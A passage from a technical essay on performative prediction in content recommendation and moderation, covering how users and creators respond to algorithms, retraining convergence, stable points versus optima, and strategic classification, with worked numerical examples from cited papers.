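A more convincing comparison is between the half of participants who expected personal recommendations at the end and the half who believed the study was about the tastes of the general population. Those expecting recommendations rated 3.6 more songs and skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds. Their instructions didn't suggest any particular behaviour, though the prospect of recommendations may also have made them more attentive.

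About 47% of participants, when asked about their own apps, described changing their behaviour to influence an algorithm. This figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers, and its results varied widely over ten attempts. The answers still show why a like can mislead. One person wanted more punk, so they gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed so they wouldn't get too many similar ones.

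A rise in likes after a new ranking launches may therefore mean that users are trying to correct it. Their behaviour depends on what they believe about the algorithm, so a platform could alter its training labels just by describing its recommender differently. The experiment can't show how large this effect is on a real service, where people have to work out for themselves what the algorithm does.

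### When users and creators shift together

Users' tastes may change in response to recommendations, while creators change their work in response to users. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) models both changes together. It represents each user's taste and each creator's style as an arrow of fixed length. The closer a user's arrow is in direction to a creator's, the more the user likes that creator's content. In each round, the recommender picks a creator for each user, usually favouring close matches. The user's arrow then turns towards content they like and away from content they dislike. Each creator's arrow turns towards the users who liked their work and away from those who didn't.

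Lin and colleagues prove that from almost every starting position, everyone ends up in a single cluster or in two clusters with opposite tastes. The proof assumes that every creator always has some minimum chance of reaching every user, and that the arrows turn slowly enough.

Engineers would not notice this from users' reactions, because users whose tastes have moved towards the available content like what they get. In one set of simulations, the average match between users and their recommendations reached 0.99 out of 1. Polarisation among creators was 0.91, where 1 means that every creator has either one particular style or its exact opposite.

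The result also complicates the collection of reference samples. Yahoo and the Chinese video platform Kuaishou have shown some items at random, which helps them learn how people react to content the recommender wouldn't have chosen. But random exposure gives every creator a chance of reaching every user, which leads to polarisation in the model. More clusters survived when the recommender chose only from each user's closest matches. With 50 creators and a weak preference for close matches, polarisation fell from 1.00 to 0.50 when each user could see only their 10 best matches, but individual users then saw almost no variety.

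This isn't a strong reason to stop collecting small random samples. The proof doesn't establish how long polarisation takes, and a tiny chance of exposure might take a very long time to have much effect. Polarisation was also weaker in simulations where some of the users' characteristics stayed fixed, as they do in real life. But in the model, even random exposure can influence what a platform later measures, so it makes sense to keep the sample small and track whether creators' styles are converging.

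### Why labelling rules need dates

Reviewers can faithfully apply a written rule that no longer fits the content. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly this can happen with videos that promote eating disorders. Some use pictures of deer to romanticise frailty. Others show Korean pop stars with captions about weight loss, a combination that was less common before the early 2020s. A picture of an empty bowl, a song about wanting a perfect body and the caption "breakfast" are harmless alone, but together they can carry a message that members of the community recognise.

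A reviewer in 2018 could reasonably have approved a video that a reviewer today would remove. If both labels enter a training set without dates, the classifier gets contradictory examples with no information to explain the difference. The platform also can't solve this by treating every video of a Korean pop star as suspicious, since most are just about music.

The wording of a rule matters as well as its age. Chen and colleagues at TikTok had trouble with a 26-word definition in the rules on sexually suggestive content, so they expanded it to almost 1,000 words. When the agent could consult expanded definitions and further examples in cases where it was unsure, it found 68.2% of violations, up from 64.6%, but the share of its violation labels that were correct fell from 89.3% to 86.2%. The test videos and underlying model were the same, so the change in the labels came from the instructions.

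Each label should therefore record when the post was made, when it was judged, under which version of the rule, and by which reviewer or model. When a rule changes, engineers can then find the labels that need rechecking. They can also have reviewers judge one set of old posts under both versions. Any difference in the labels must come from the rule or from how reviewers apply it, because creators can't have changed posts that already exist. Reviewers' standards drift even when the rule stays the same, so they should also judge some of these posts again under the old wording.

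Someone also has to notice when a rule needs revising. Shaveet and colleagues propose datasets whose inclusion criteria change as the content does. People who know the community's current codes would work with clinicians, explaining what a video means so that the clinicians can judge whether it promotes an eating disorder. The people who know the codes might include some in recovery who still come across such videos in their feeds, so a platform would have to make sure the work didn't harm them. The researchers have built a labelled TikTok dataset covering one year and are developing a system to update such datasets regularly, but they have not yet tested whether it helps a classifier keep up.

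## Retraining, and what repeated retraining converges to

Once engineers have chosen their labels, they retrain the classifier, and the cycle of deployment, adaptation and relabelling starts again. The cycle can continue forever or settle at a stable point, which is a model that retraining leaves unchanged. Researchers understand fairly well when it settles. A stable model isn't necessarily a good one, though, because retraining can settle on a ranking that puts the worse of two videos first.

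### Stable points and performative optima

Let Err(θ, D(φ)) be the average error of model θ on the data that appear while the platform runs model φ. Repeated retraining then follows the rule

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the smallest Err(θ, D(θₜ)).

In this notation, a stable point θ* satisfies

θ* = the θ with the smallest Err(θ, D(θ*)).

A *performative optimum* is the model with the lowest error once the response to each possible model counts:

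θ° = the θ with the smallest Err(θ, D(θ)).

As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, engineers can test whether the current model is a stable point using only data collected under it. They fit the best model to those data and check whether it does better on them than the current one. They have no such test for an optimum, because they would need to know what data every other model would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because data collected under the model give no evidence against it, even if a better model exists.

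Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic fits a video site. Let *x* be 1 for videos with clear sound and −1 for videos with muffled sound. The site predicts that a viewer will finish a video with probability ½ + θ*x*. The true probability is

½ + μ*x* + εθ*x*,

where μ is the real effect of the sound and ε is the effect of the prediction, since the site promotes videos that it expects people to finish. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the models compare as follows:

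| Model | θ | Predicted finishes, clear sound | Actual finishes, clear sound | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit to data without feedback, μ | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable point, μ/(1 − ε) | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Performative optimum, μ/(1 − 2ε) | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The ordinary fit is slightly wrong as soon as the site deploys it. Retraining moves θ from 0.20 to 0.24, then to 0.248, and so on towards 0.25, where predictions and outcomes agree.

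The optimum has the lowest error even though its predictions are exaggerated, because those predictions change what viewers do. More viewers finish the clear videos and fewer finish the muffled ones, which makes both outcomes closer to certain and so easier to predict.

With other numbers, retraining can converge to the model with the highest error. Suppose the sound makes no difference (μ = 0), the feedback is strong (ε = 0.6), and θ can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. Each round multiplies θ by 0.6, so retraining converges to 0. The site then predicts 50% for every video, with an average squared error of 0.25, the highest of any model in the range. At θ = 0.5 the error would be only 0.20, because predicting a difference between the videos would create one. Most people would still prefer the model at 0, because it is the only one that correctly treats the sound as irrelevant, so low error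 is a poor reason to choose a model when predictions have this much influence.

### When retraining settles down

The main theorem in Perdomo and colleagues' 2020 paper gives a condition under which retraining converges, and it depends on three quantities:

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data can move when the model does. If the parameters of two models are a distance of 1 apart, the data they produce are at most ε apart. (The paper uses the earth mover's distance, the least movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other.)
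- The *curvature* γ is the least rate at which the slope of the error grows as the parameters move away from the best fit.
- The *smoothness* L limits how much that slope can change when a data point moves by one unit.

If ε < γ/L, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model. The reason takes three steps:

1. If two models are a distance *d* apart, their data are at most ε*d* apart.
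2. Moving the data that far changes the slope of the average error by at most Lε*d*.
3. The best fit is where the slope is zero. Since the slope grows at a rate of at least γ, the best fit can move by at most Lε*d*/γ.

Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εL/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its initial value. The theorem also covers strategic classification, where nobody had previously shown that retraining converges.

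A second theorem shows that the stable point is at most 2Kε/γ from the optimum, where K is the most that the error on one data point can change when the point moves by one unit. When ε is small, the two models are close and engineers lose little by retraining until the model stops changing. This bound is less helpful when ε is large, as in the example where retraining converged to the highest error.

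The condition can be hard to satisfy. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) simulated loan applicants who alter their details to suit a bank's model. There, γ/L was about 0.01, so the theorem guaranteed convergence only if applicants barely responded to the model. The paper also proved that γ/L is a sharp threshold for gradient descent, which adjusts the model a little at a time instead of refitting it completely. Above the threshold, some responses prevent gradient descent from converging.

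If the error has no curvature, retraining can fail to converge even when feedback is very weak. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples, the error is L*y*θ, θ lies between −1 and 1, and the label *y* equals εθ. This error is linear in θ, so the best fit is always at one end of the range. Unless θ starts at exactly 0, retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

### A filter that goes on and off

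In another counterexample, the model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, and its error is (*y* − θ)². The label *y* is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 if θ is below ½. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists.

This example can describe a spam filter that is on when θ is at least ½. When the filter is on, a group of spammers gives up, so the next batch of labels contains no spam. The retrained model then predicts none, and the filter turns off. The spammers return, the labels fill with spam, and retraining turns the filter on again. Each model fits the latest data perfectly, but every forecast has an error of 1, the largest possible.

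The performative optimum is θ = ½, with an error of 0.25. It keeps the filter on and predicts a moderate amount of spam, though none arrives. Engineers who look only at current data would have no reason to choose it, because a filter that deters all spam leaves none in the training data. They would also need to know what happened when the filter was off.

The theorem doesn't apply here because the response jumps at ½, so no finite ε describes it. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that such jumps arise whenever people act on a prediction only if it crosses a threshold, as doctors and schools often do. Most removal filters also use a threshold. If a thousand copies of one post score just below it, a tiny change in the model can cause the filter to remove all of them.

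Even without jumps, strong feedback makes stable points hard to find. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that once εL/γ is slightly above 1, finding a single stable model is PPAD-complete. That makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows a fast method. They also proved that any method can need exponentially many rounds of retraining. These are worst-case results, so a particular site may have an easier problem, but engineers can't count on that without knowing how people respond.

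One way to satisfy the condition is to penalize large parameters, which increases γ. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that the penalty can also destroy the meaningful stable points. An extreme penalty, for example, makes every model predict nearly zero, which is stable but useless.

### Hardt's stable signal

In July 2026, Hardt got a more hopeful result by making stronger assumptions about the feedback. As in the watch-time example, the average label for a video is *s* + β*f*, where *f* is the deployed model's prediction, β is the feedback strength, and *s* is the stable signal multiplied by its strength (written α*f\** earlier).

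The engineers retrain by minimising squared error plus a penalty δ on large predictions. If the last model predicted *fₜ*, the average label is *m* = *s* + β*fₜ*, and the new prediction *a* minimises

(*a* − *m*)² + δ*a*².

The slope of this expression is zero when *a* = *m*/(1 + δ), so each round of retraining gives

*fₜ₊₁* = (*s* + β*fₜ*)/(1 + δ).

The predictions converge to *s*/(1 + δ − β) if β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. A large enough penalty δ therefore makes retraining converge no matter how strong the feedback β is. This result also holds if the mix of videos changes in response to the model, because the best prediction for each kind of video doesn't depend on how many videos of that kind there are.

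If a video has *s* = 2 minutes and β = 0.8, and retraining starts from a prediction of zero with no penalty, the predictions are 2, 3.6, 4.88 and so on, approaching 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10. They come within 1% of 10 after 21 rounds. At the limit, the site correctly predicts 10 minutes of viewing, but only 2 of those minutes come directly from the stable signal.

Engineers don't have to wait for convergence to learn this. Each change in the prediction is β times the one before, so three consecutive predictions are enough:

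β = (4.88 − 3.6)/(3.6 − 2) = 1.28/1.6 = 0.8

*s* = 3.6 − 0.8 × 2 = 2.

With a penalty, one multiplies both results by 1 + δ. Hardt also uses the estimates to jump straight to the stable point.

If β is 1 and there is no penalty, no stable point exists, and the predictions grow by *s* every round. If β is above 1, they grow by more each round. Real viewing time can't grow forever, so feedback that strong must weaken at some point. Until then, a penalty can keep the predictions from growing without limit. With β = 1.2 and δ = 1, for example, they converge to 2/(2 − 1.2) = 2.5.

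### Does retraining find quality?

Hardt concludes, optimistically, that even if clicks depend 90% on the site's ranking and 10% on the item's quality, retraining will eventually settle on quality. This follows from the formula if β is 0.9 for every item, because all the predictions then converge to the same multiple of the stable signal *s*, which puts the items in order of *s*. Removing 99% of the starting model's influence takes 44 rounds, which is almost four years of monthly retraining, and many of the original videos would be out of date by then.

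The conclusion is much weaker if feedback differs between items. For example, video A might have *s* = 3 and β = 0.5, while video B has *s* = 2 and β = 0.8, perhaps because B's format benefits more from a prominent place in the feed.

| Penalty δ | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | Wrong |
| 0.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 | Tied |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.67 | Right |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.48 | Right |

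Without a penalty, retraining settles on the wrong order. With δ = 1 the order is right, but the site predicts only half the minutes people watch, so it can't use the same numbers to forecast its advertising income. Hardt acknowledges that when β varies, the unpenalised stable point need not align with the stable signal. Engineers who know each β can recover the signal by multiplying each penalised prediction by 1 + δ − β, which gives 2.0 × 1.5 = 3 for A and 1.67 × 1.2 = 2 for B. Converting the predictions back to the original stable point would restore the wrong order.

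A penalty works here because smaller predictions cause less feedback. But if a site only sorts videos by their predictions, halving every prediction leaves the feed unchanged. Hardt's second method, for rankings, rescales all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. If β is the same for every item, this method recovers the direction of the stable signal however strong the feedback is, from any starting point except the exact opposite of the signal. It can still fail if β differs between items. With a fixed size of 1 and β ten times as large, at 5 for A and 8 for B, the method settles on about 0.56 for A and 0.83 for B, which is the wrong order again.

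The result also assumes that every input has a stable signal and that no new kinds of input appear, though the model may change how common the existing kinds are. Creators break the second assumption when they invent a code word or a format, although this is an inference about platforms that Hardt doesn't test. When TikTok users first wrote "unalive", a filter had no past data on the word from which retraining could recover a signal. If creators keep switching to new words, the filter may never go through the dozens of retraining rounds it needs on any of them.

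Gaming causes trouble even with familiar inputs. If creators pad their descriptions because the site rewards long ones, the same input comes with worse videos, so the model has lowered *s*, which was supposed to be stable.

A signal can also be stable without being valuable. If a misleading thumbnail attracts clicks wherever the site puts it, its appeal is part of *s*, and so is any constant prejudice among viewers or reviewers. Retraining can at best separate what the model caused from what it didn't. A site has to ask viewers or use some other measure to learn whether what the model didn't cause is quality.

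Ordinary drift makes it harder to separate the signal *s* from β. Suppose a school holiday raises *s* from 2 to 3 just before the third round. The predictions are then 2, 3.6 and 5.88, and the three-prediction method gives β = 2.28/1.6 = 1.43. The estimated signal is 0.75 minutes, and the estimated stable point is below zero. In Hardt's equations, which include terms for this drift, the ratio no longer isolates β when the environment changes.

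A site can avoid this problem with an A/B test, because a holiday affects both groups alike. If the two models predict 2 and 6 minutes for the same video, and their groups watch for 3.6 and 6.8 minutes, then β = 3.2/4 = 0.8. The test misses most of how creators respond, but it is a better basis for choosing a penalty than three predictions from different months.

### Keeping the old data

The spam filter failed because each model learned only from the latest data. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, a paper first released in February, show what happens if it learns from all past data instead. The best prediction is then the average of every label so far. Starting with the filter on, the predictions run

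1, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43, …

and close in on 0.5, the performative optimum.

This is a case of a general theorem about algorithms with *no regret*. An algorithm's regret is its total error minus that of the single model that would have done best on the same data. The algorithm has no regret if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Refitting to all past data has no regret when the error has enough curvature, because the regret then grows only with the logarithm of T.

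Farina and Perdomo prove that if a site picks at random among the T models such an algorithm has produced, the mixture is stable to within regret/T, meaning that no single model would have beaten the mixture by more than that amount on the data the mixture produces. The theorem requires no assumption about how people respond, so it holds even when their responses jump or the feedback is very strong. The hardness result of Anagnostides and colleagues doesn't apply because it concerns finding a single stable model, not a mixture.

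The guarantee applies to a random mixture of past models, not to the latest one, which is the model most sites would deploy. To use it literally, a site would have to keep its early models running, and creators would have to respond to each one as they did before. Creators who see a mixture of decisions may respond to the mixture instead. Farina and Perdomo also have a version for data that depend on the whole history of models. It makes no assumption about how creators respond, but it only guarantees that the sequence of models did about as well as any fixed model would have done on the data that actually appeared, not on the data that the fixed model would have produced if the site had deployed it.

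A stable solution can also have high error. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work with examples in which the error is the highest possible, as in the case where sound made no difference.

It also does not imply less harm. In the spam example, the predictions settle near 0.5 but keep crossing the threshold, so the filter is still on in one round and off in the next. The spammers come back every other round, as they did before. Keeping the old data improves the forecast but does not protect users. To protect them, the engineers would have to decide separately to keep the filter on.

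Finally, the algorithms in the paper need a convex error, one with a single valley, which large neural networks generally don't have.

### How often to retrain

Every deployment changes the data, so a site that retrains more often doesn't necessarily stabilize sooner. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared deploying after every new data point with collecting progressively larger batches between deployments. In their simulations, frequent deployment did better when feedback was weak, because the data barely changed and each update was useful immediately. Waiting did better when feedback was strong, and it also requires fewer deployments. Under their bounds, making the squared distance from the stable point 100 times smaller takes about 100 times as many deployments with constant updating, but about 10 times as many if the batches grow with the square of the round number. Those growing batches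 require around 1,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times as much for constant updating.

Farina and Perdomo's September paper suggests that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. The paper gives a method that finds a stable mixture in roughly *d* log(1/*a*) deployments, where *d* is the number of parameters and *a* is the acceptable gap from stability. It also proves that no method can do much better for the hardest responses when the gap is small enough. For 100 parameters and a gap of 0.01, the formula gives about 460 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors, which would take nearly 13 years at 36 a year. A modern classifier has far more than 100 parameters, so a platform can't expect to stabilise one against every possible response. It has to rely on the response being simpler than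 the worst case, or retrain only a small part of the model.

Changes from outside are the main argument for retraining often. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study data that are partly a response to the model and partly independent of it:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − *w*) D(θ) + *w*Pₜ,

where Pₜ is the outside part in round *t* and *w* is its share, which may also vary over time. They conclude that retraining on the latest data works when the outside part changes slowly but not when it changes unpredictably, because each model is fitted to conditions that have already passed. In simulations based on 30,000 credit records, a larger outside share increased the cumulative loss relative to the stable points when that part jumped at random, and reduced it when that part stayed fixed.

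A site should therefore retrain promptly after a lasting change, such as a new slang term that has spread well beyond the people avoiding the filter. A short-lived change is a poor reason to retrain, since it may end before the new model is live. When creators are responding to the model itself, it makes sense to wait until their response has settled before collecting labels, because labels from the first days after a launch describe content that people made for the previous model.

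### How strongly to retrain

Engineers must also decide how far to move from the old model to the new one. Suppose 20 harmful posts would appear each day if a filter predicted none, and each post it predicts deters 0.9 of a post. This is Hardt's update with *s* = 20 and β = −0.9. With full retraining, the predictions run 0, 20, 2, 18.2, 3.6 and keep swinging for many rounds before settling near 10.5. If the engineers move only halfway to the new fit each time, the predictions run 0, 10, 10.5 and barely change after that.

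Smaller steps reduce the swings but don't change where retraining ends up, so they don't help when feedback is positive. With half steps, the video with *s* = 2 and β = 0.8 would still converge to 10 minutes, but getting within 1% would take 44 rounds instead of 21. Videos A and B would end up in the same wrong order.

To change that, engineers can use a penalty or add reference data. Lee and Zrnic's formula suggests why reference data should help. A fixed share *w* of outside data multiplies εL/γ by 1 − *w*, so if half the data don't respond to the model, retraining can still converge at twice the sensitivity. For Hardt's videos, suppose half of the training labels come from viewers who saw each video in a random position. Those labels average *s*, and the others average *s* + β*f*. Retraining then settles at *s*/(1 − β/2), which is 4.0 minutes for A and 3.3 for B. The order is right, as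 with δ = 1, but the predictions are twice as large because no penalty shrinks them.

This calculation assumes that random display removes all the feedback, which it won't if creators made the videos with the ranking in mind. Few sites could show half their videos at random, but a site can give a small random sample more weight in training, though this makes its predictions noisier. For these two videos, any weight above about 29% corrects the order.

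The right weight or penalty depends on how much β varies, so a site should estimate β separately for its main formats and topics. If the estimates are similar, even strong feedback will mostly inflate the predictions without reordering them. If they differ widely, engineers can increase the weight or the penalty gradually and compare the resulting order with survey ratings of randomly shown videos. They should do this even if retraining has stopped changing the model, because retraining would also leave predictions of 6 minutes for A and 10 for B unchanged.

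## Training for the response creators will make

Instead of waiting for creators to respond to a new model and then retraining, a platform could try to predict the response and allow for it before deploying the model. Strategic classification offers a way to do this. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, describe a rule *f* that gives *x* the value 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't. Everyone who knows the rule then makes the change that brings the largest gain after subtracting its cost. This is their *best response*:

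Δ(*x*) = the *x*′ with the largest *f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′),

where *c*(*x*, *x*′) is the cost of changing *x* into *x*′, measured against the value of passing. Ordinary training looks for the rule that is right most often about *x*. Strategic classification looks for the rule that is right most often about Δ(*x*), so it aims for the performative optimum and not just a stable point.

### A cutoff that leaves room for evasion

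Suppose a filter scores posts from 0 to 10 and removes those at or above a cutoff. There are equal numbers of acceptable and violating posts, with acceptable posts' scores spread evenly from 0 to 5 and violating posts' scores spread evenly from 5 to 10. Any creator can reword a post to lower its score by up to 1, and will do so if that prevents its removal. Rewording doesn't change whether the post breaks the rules.

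A cutoff of 5 makes no mistakes on posts nobody has reworded. After launch, creators whose violating posts score between 5 and 6 reword them to score just under 5, so one violating post in five stays up.

The engineers relabel the current posts and retrain. The evading posts are all clustered just under 5, so the new cutoff needs to be only slightly lower to catch them. Creators then move their posts just under the new cutoff and evade it again. As the cutoff falls, the cluster below it also takes in acceptable posts that would otherwise now be removed. At about 4.5, the cluster is half acceptable and half violating, so lowering the cutoff further would no longer reduce errors on the current data. Retraining stops there, with one violating post in ten still getting through. If acceptable posts outnumbered violating ones by ten to one, it would stop at about 4.9, with 18% getting through.

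An engineer who predicts how creators will respond can set the cutoff at 4 immediately. No violating post can get below it, and the acceptable posts that score between 4 and 5 can all stay up if their creators reword them. The filter then makes no mistakes, but one in five creators of acceptable posts has to reword a post.

Ordinary retraining could also undo this choice. Under a cutoff of 4, every acceptable post ends up below 4 and every violating post stays at 5 or above, so any cutoff between 4 and 5 fits the data perfectly. If the software sets the cutoff at the midpoint, one violating post in ten gets through again. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) gives a similar warning about scoring rules. The engineers therefore have to predict how creators will respond every time they retrain.

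### The burden on innocent creators

Milli and colleagues define a rule's *social burden* as the average cost that people who deserve to pass would have to pay in order to pass. If lowering a score by one point costs one unit, the cutoffs compare as follows:

| Cutoff | Violating posts that stay up | Acceptable creators who must alter a post | Average burden per acceptable creator |
|---|---|---|---|
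| 5 | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| 4.5 | 10% | 10% | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0% | 20% | 0.1 |

A cutoff of 4.5 stops half of the evasion with a quarter of the burden, because fewer creators of acceptable posts have to change anything and those who do have less to change. There is no reason to set the cutoff below 4. At 3.5, the filter catches no more violations than at 4, and it removes one in ten acceptable posts because their creators can't lower the scores far enough.

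Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds whenever looking more deserving takes effort, and more effort the further one goes. Under that condition, any rule that is more accurate than the ordinary rule after people respond also imposes a larger burden. They criticise earlier research for considering only the two ends of the range, and expect the right choice in practice to lie between them. The condition may not hold for content, since respelling one word could disguise a mild post and a vicious one with equally little effort.

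They also show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate. In the cutoff example, suppose sex educators' acceptable posts all score between 4 and 5 because they use words that also appear in violating posts. With a cutoff of 4, the filter would still be 100% accurate, but every sex educator would have to alter their posts, and their average burden would be 0.5, five times the average for acceptable creators as a whole.

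### When some creators can change more than others

Many models add up weighted features instead of applying a single cutoff. Suppose a ranking gives a video *w* points for each unit of some feature *x*, and changing the feature from *x* to *x*′ costs its creator ½*c*(*x*′ − *x*)². The creator maximises

*wx*′ − ½*c*(*x*′ − *x*)².

The slope is zero when *w* = *c*(*x*′ − *x*), so the best response is

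*x*′ = *x* + *w*/*c*.

Creators change a feature more if it earns more points or costs less to change.

If *c* is the same for everyone, gaming raises every score by the same amount, *w*²/*c*. This wastes the creators' effort but leaves the order of the videos unchanged, so the ranking is as accurate as before. The platform can also subtract the increase from its forecasts.

The ranking gets worse when changing a feature is harder for some creators than for others. Suppose the feature's starting value accurately reflects quality, and video A starts at 3 while video B starts at 4. The difficulty of raising the feature is 1 for A's creator, who is good at gaming, and 4 for B's. With a weight of 2, A rises to 5 and B to 4.5, so the worse video comes first. With a weight of 1, A rises to 4 and B to 4.25, so B correctly comes first. The platform should therefore put less weight on features that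 some creators can change much more easily than others, even if those features predicted quality well before the launch.

Björkegren and colleagues build this into training. Instead of fitting weights to the features they observed, they choose the constant *b* and the weights that minimise the average of

(*y* − *b* − *w*(*x* + *w*/*c*))²,

where *y* is the score a person ought to get. With several features, *w* and *x* become lists and *c* becomes a table of costs.

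In one simulation, the most informative of three features was also the easiest to manipulate, and half the people could manipulate their features ten times as easily as the rest. Weights fitted without allowing for people's response had an average squared error of 0.25 on the training data and about 4,200 once people responded. Retraining then alternated between two bad rules, with errors of about 1,490 and 4,210. Weights that allowed for the response had a higher error on the training data, 7.3, but an error of only 6.9 in use. The researchers chose these settings to show how much damage manipulation can do, so the size of the gap can't be used to predict results elsewhere.

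### A recommender that predicts what creators will make

Eilat and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Performative Recommendation*, used the same idea to encourage creators to make more varied content. Recommenders often add variety by skipping items that resemble ones higher in the list, which changes what users see but not what creators produce.

Like Lin and colleagues' model, their system represents tastes and items as arrows, here all of length 1, and it scores an item by how closely its arrow matches a user's. Creators want a high average score among the users who might see their item. If *v* is the average direction of those users' arrows, the best response is

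*x*′ = (*v* + 2κ*x*) / |*v* + 2κ*x*|,

where κ (α in the paper) sets the cost of change, and the division keeps the arrow's length at 1. If an item points east and its audience points north, the item turns 79° towards the audience when κ is 0.1, but only 14° when κ is 2.

The system learns the users' arrows by maximising

ranking accuracy on current items + λ × variety of the top items after the predicted changes,

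where λ sets the importance of variety. Both terms are averages over users. Eilat and Rosenfeld replace the ranking step with a smooth approximation, so the software can calculate how a small change in any user's arrow would affect what creators make. The system can then bend its picture of users' tastes slightly to send creators in different directions, at some cost in accuracy. It measures accuracy only on current items because predicting how users would rate items that don't exist yet is much harder.

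The method depends on items having different audiences. Eilat and Rosenfeld prove that if two items have exactly the same potential audience and creators can change their items without penalty, both creators move their items to the same place whatever the system does. If each audience includes just one user whom the other lacks, and the audiences share at least two users, the system can in theory push the items in opposite directions, provided it ignores accuracy.

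The first experiments tested the method on artificial data with 200 items and 50 users. When changes were free and the system gave variety no weight (λ = 0), one round of changes eliminated variety, even when users' tastes were fairly diverse. Raising λ to 0.05 was enough to produce substantial variety. Over several rounds, variety collapsed when κ was below 1, even with a large λ, but rose sharply at κ = 1. With higher costs, it grew more slowly and steadily.

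A second set of experiments used Yelp reviews from 236 users, covering 1,520 restaurants with 43 features such as cuisine and noise level. The system recommended ten restaurants to each user and retrained for ten rounds. With κ = 0.1, the results were:

- When the system trained only for accuracy, variety fell by about 40%. Re-ranking the lists helped only slightly.
- Anticipating restaurants' changes kept variety at or slightly above its starting level, with accuracy at most 0.02 lower on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking.
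- When the researchers allowed accuracy to fall by about 13%, anticipating the changes doubled variety. A system that rewarded variety only among current restaurants kept about 80% of the original variety for the same loss.
- When they switched off the reward for variety after five rounds, variety dropped immediately.

With κ = 2, rewarding current variety eventually worked as well as anticipating changes, but it took longer. Restaurants changed so little between rounds that their current features predicted their next ones well.

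The experiments simulated restaurants' changes using the formula for *x*′, which the system also used to predict those changes. A neural network trained on past reviews supplied users' ratings of the altered restaurants. A real noodle bar couldn't make a 79° change towards pizza between two rounds of retraining. The results show that the optimisation works if creators behave as the formula describes, but they aren't evidence that real creators do.

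The accuracy-only system scored almost perfectly as variety disappeared. Eilat and Rosenfeld suggest that the restaurants had become so similar that almost any ranking of them was nearly right.

### What the platform has to know

To choose the cutoff of 4, the engineers had to know how far creators could lower their scores, whether creators knew about the cutoff, and whether rewording left violations in place. If they are wrong about the first two, the same cutoff performs as follows:

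| What is actually true | Violating posts that stay up | Acceptable posts removed | Better cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators can lower a score by 1, as assumed | 0% | 0% | 4 |
| They can lower it by only 0.5 | 0% | 10% | 4.5 |
| They can lower it by 2 | 20% | 0% | 3 |
| They can lower it by 1, but acceptable creators don't know they need to | 0% | 20% | 5, if violations are rare |

The last row may be the most realistic for moderation. People who regularly break the rules have a strong reason to learn how a filter works, while someone posting about a novel may not expect to be flagged. Even in Zhao's film summaries, creators left most sensitive words unaltered. A strict cutoff that relies on innocent people to adapt will remove many of their posts if they don't.

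Rewording may also be an improvement. If lowering the score means taking out the insult that broke the rule, a cutoff of 5 leads one violating creator in five to make an acceptable post. At a cutoff of 4, violating creators have no reason to try because they can't reach it, and acceptable creators still have to make needless changes. A platform that can't tell gaming from improvement should be reluctant to move its cutoff far. Björkegren and colleagues consider only gaming, and *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of their paper, states that the model excludes cases such as a student who raises a test score by studying. Eilat and Rosenfeld do let a restaurant's changes affect how much people like it.

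Rough cost estimates can still help. In a simulation in the 2020 paper, the researchers assumed that manipulation had twice its true cost and ignored how changing one feature affects the cost of changing another. The resulting rule had an error of 10.8, compared with 1.9 when they knew the costs and almost 4,000 for ordinary training. Two rounds of retraining then reduced the error to 2.5. A platform could therefore use a rough prediction to avoid the worst early models and correct the remaining error by retraining, though the simulated people still responded exactly as modeled.

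Eilat and Rosenfeld found that the direction of the mistake matters. When κ was really 1, assuming anything from 0.6 to 1.4 made little difference. But when the assumed value was 0.5 and the true value was 0.1, creators changed much more than predicted, and variety suffered badly. Overestimating how much creators would change improved variety. This is not always the safe choice, though, because in content moderation the same overestimate removes innocent posts.

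### Learning the shift from earlier launches

A platform that has retrained many times could learn how its data respond from its own records, without estimating anybody's costs. Demirel, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adjusting Pretrained Backbones for Performativity*, do this for changes in how common each class of content is. The method has four steps:

1. After each launch, record how accurate the deployed model was on each class.
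2. In the next round, record what share of the data each class makes up.
3. Train a small neural network to predict those shares from the accuracies.
4. Before the next launch, multiply the main model's probability for each class by the predicted share and divide by the share in its original training data. Then choose the class with the highest result.

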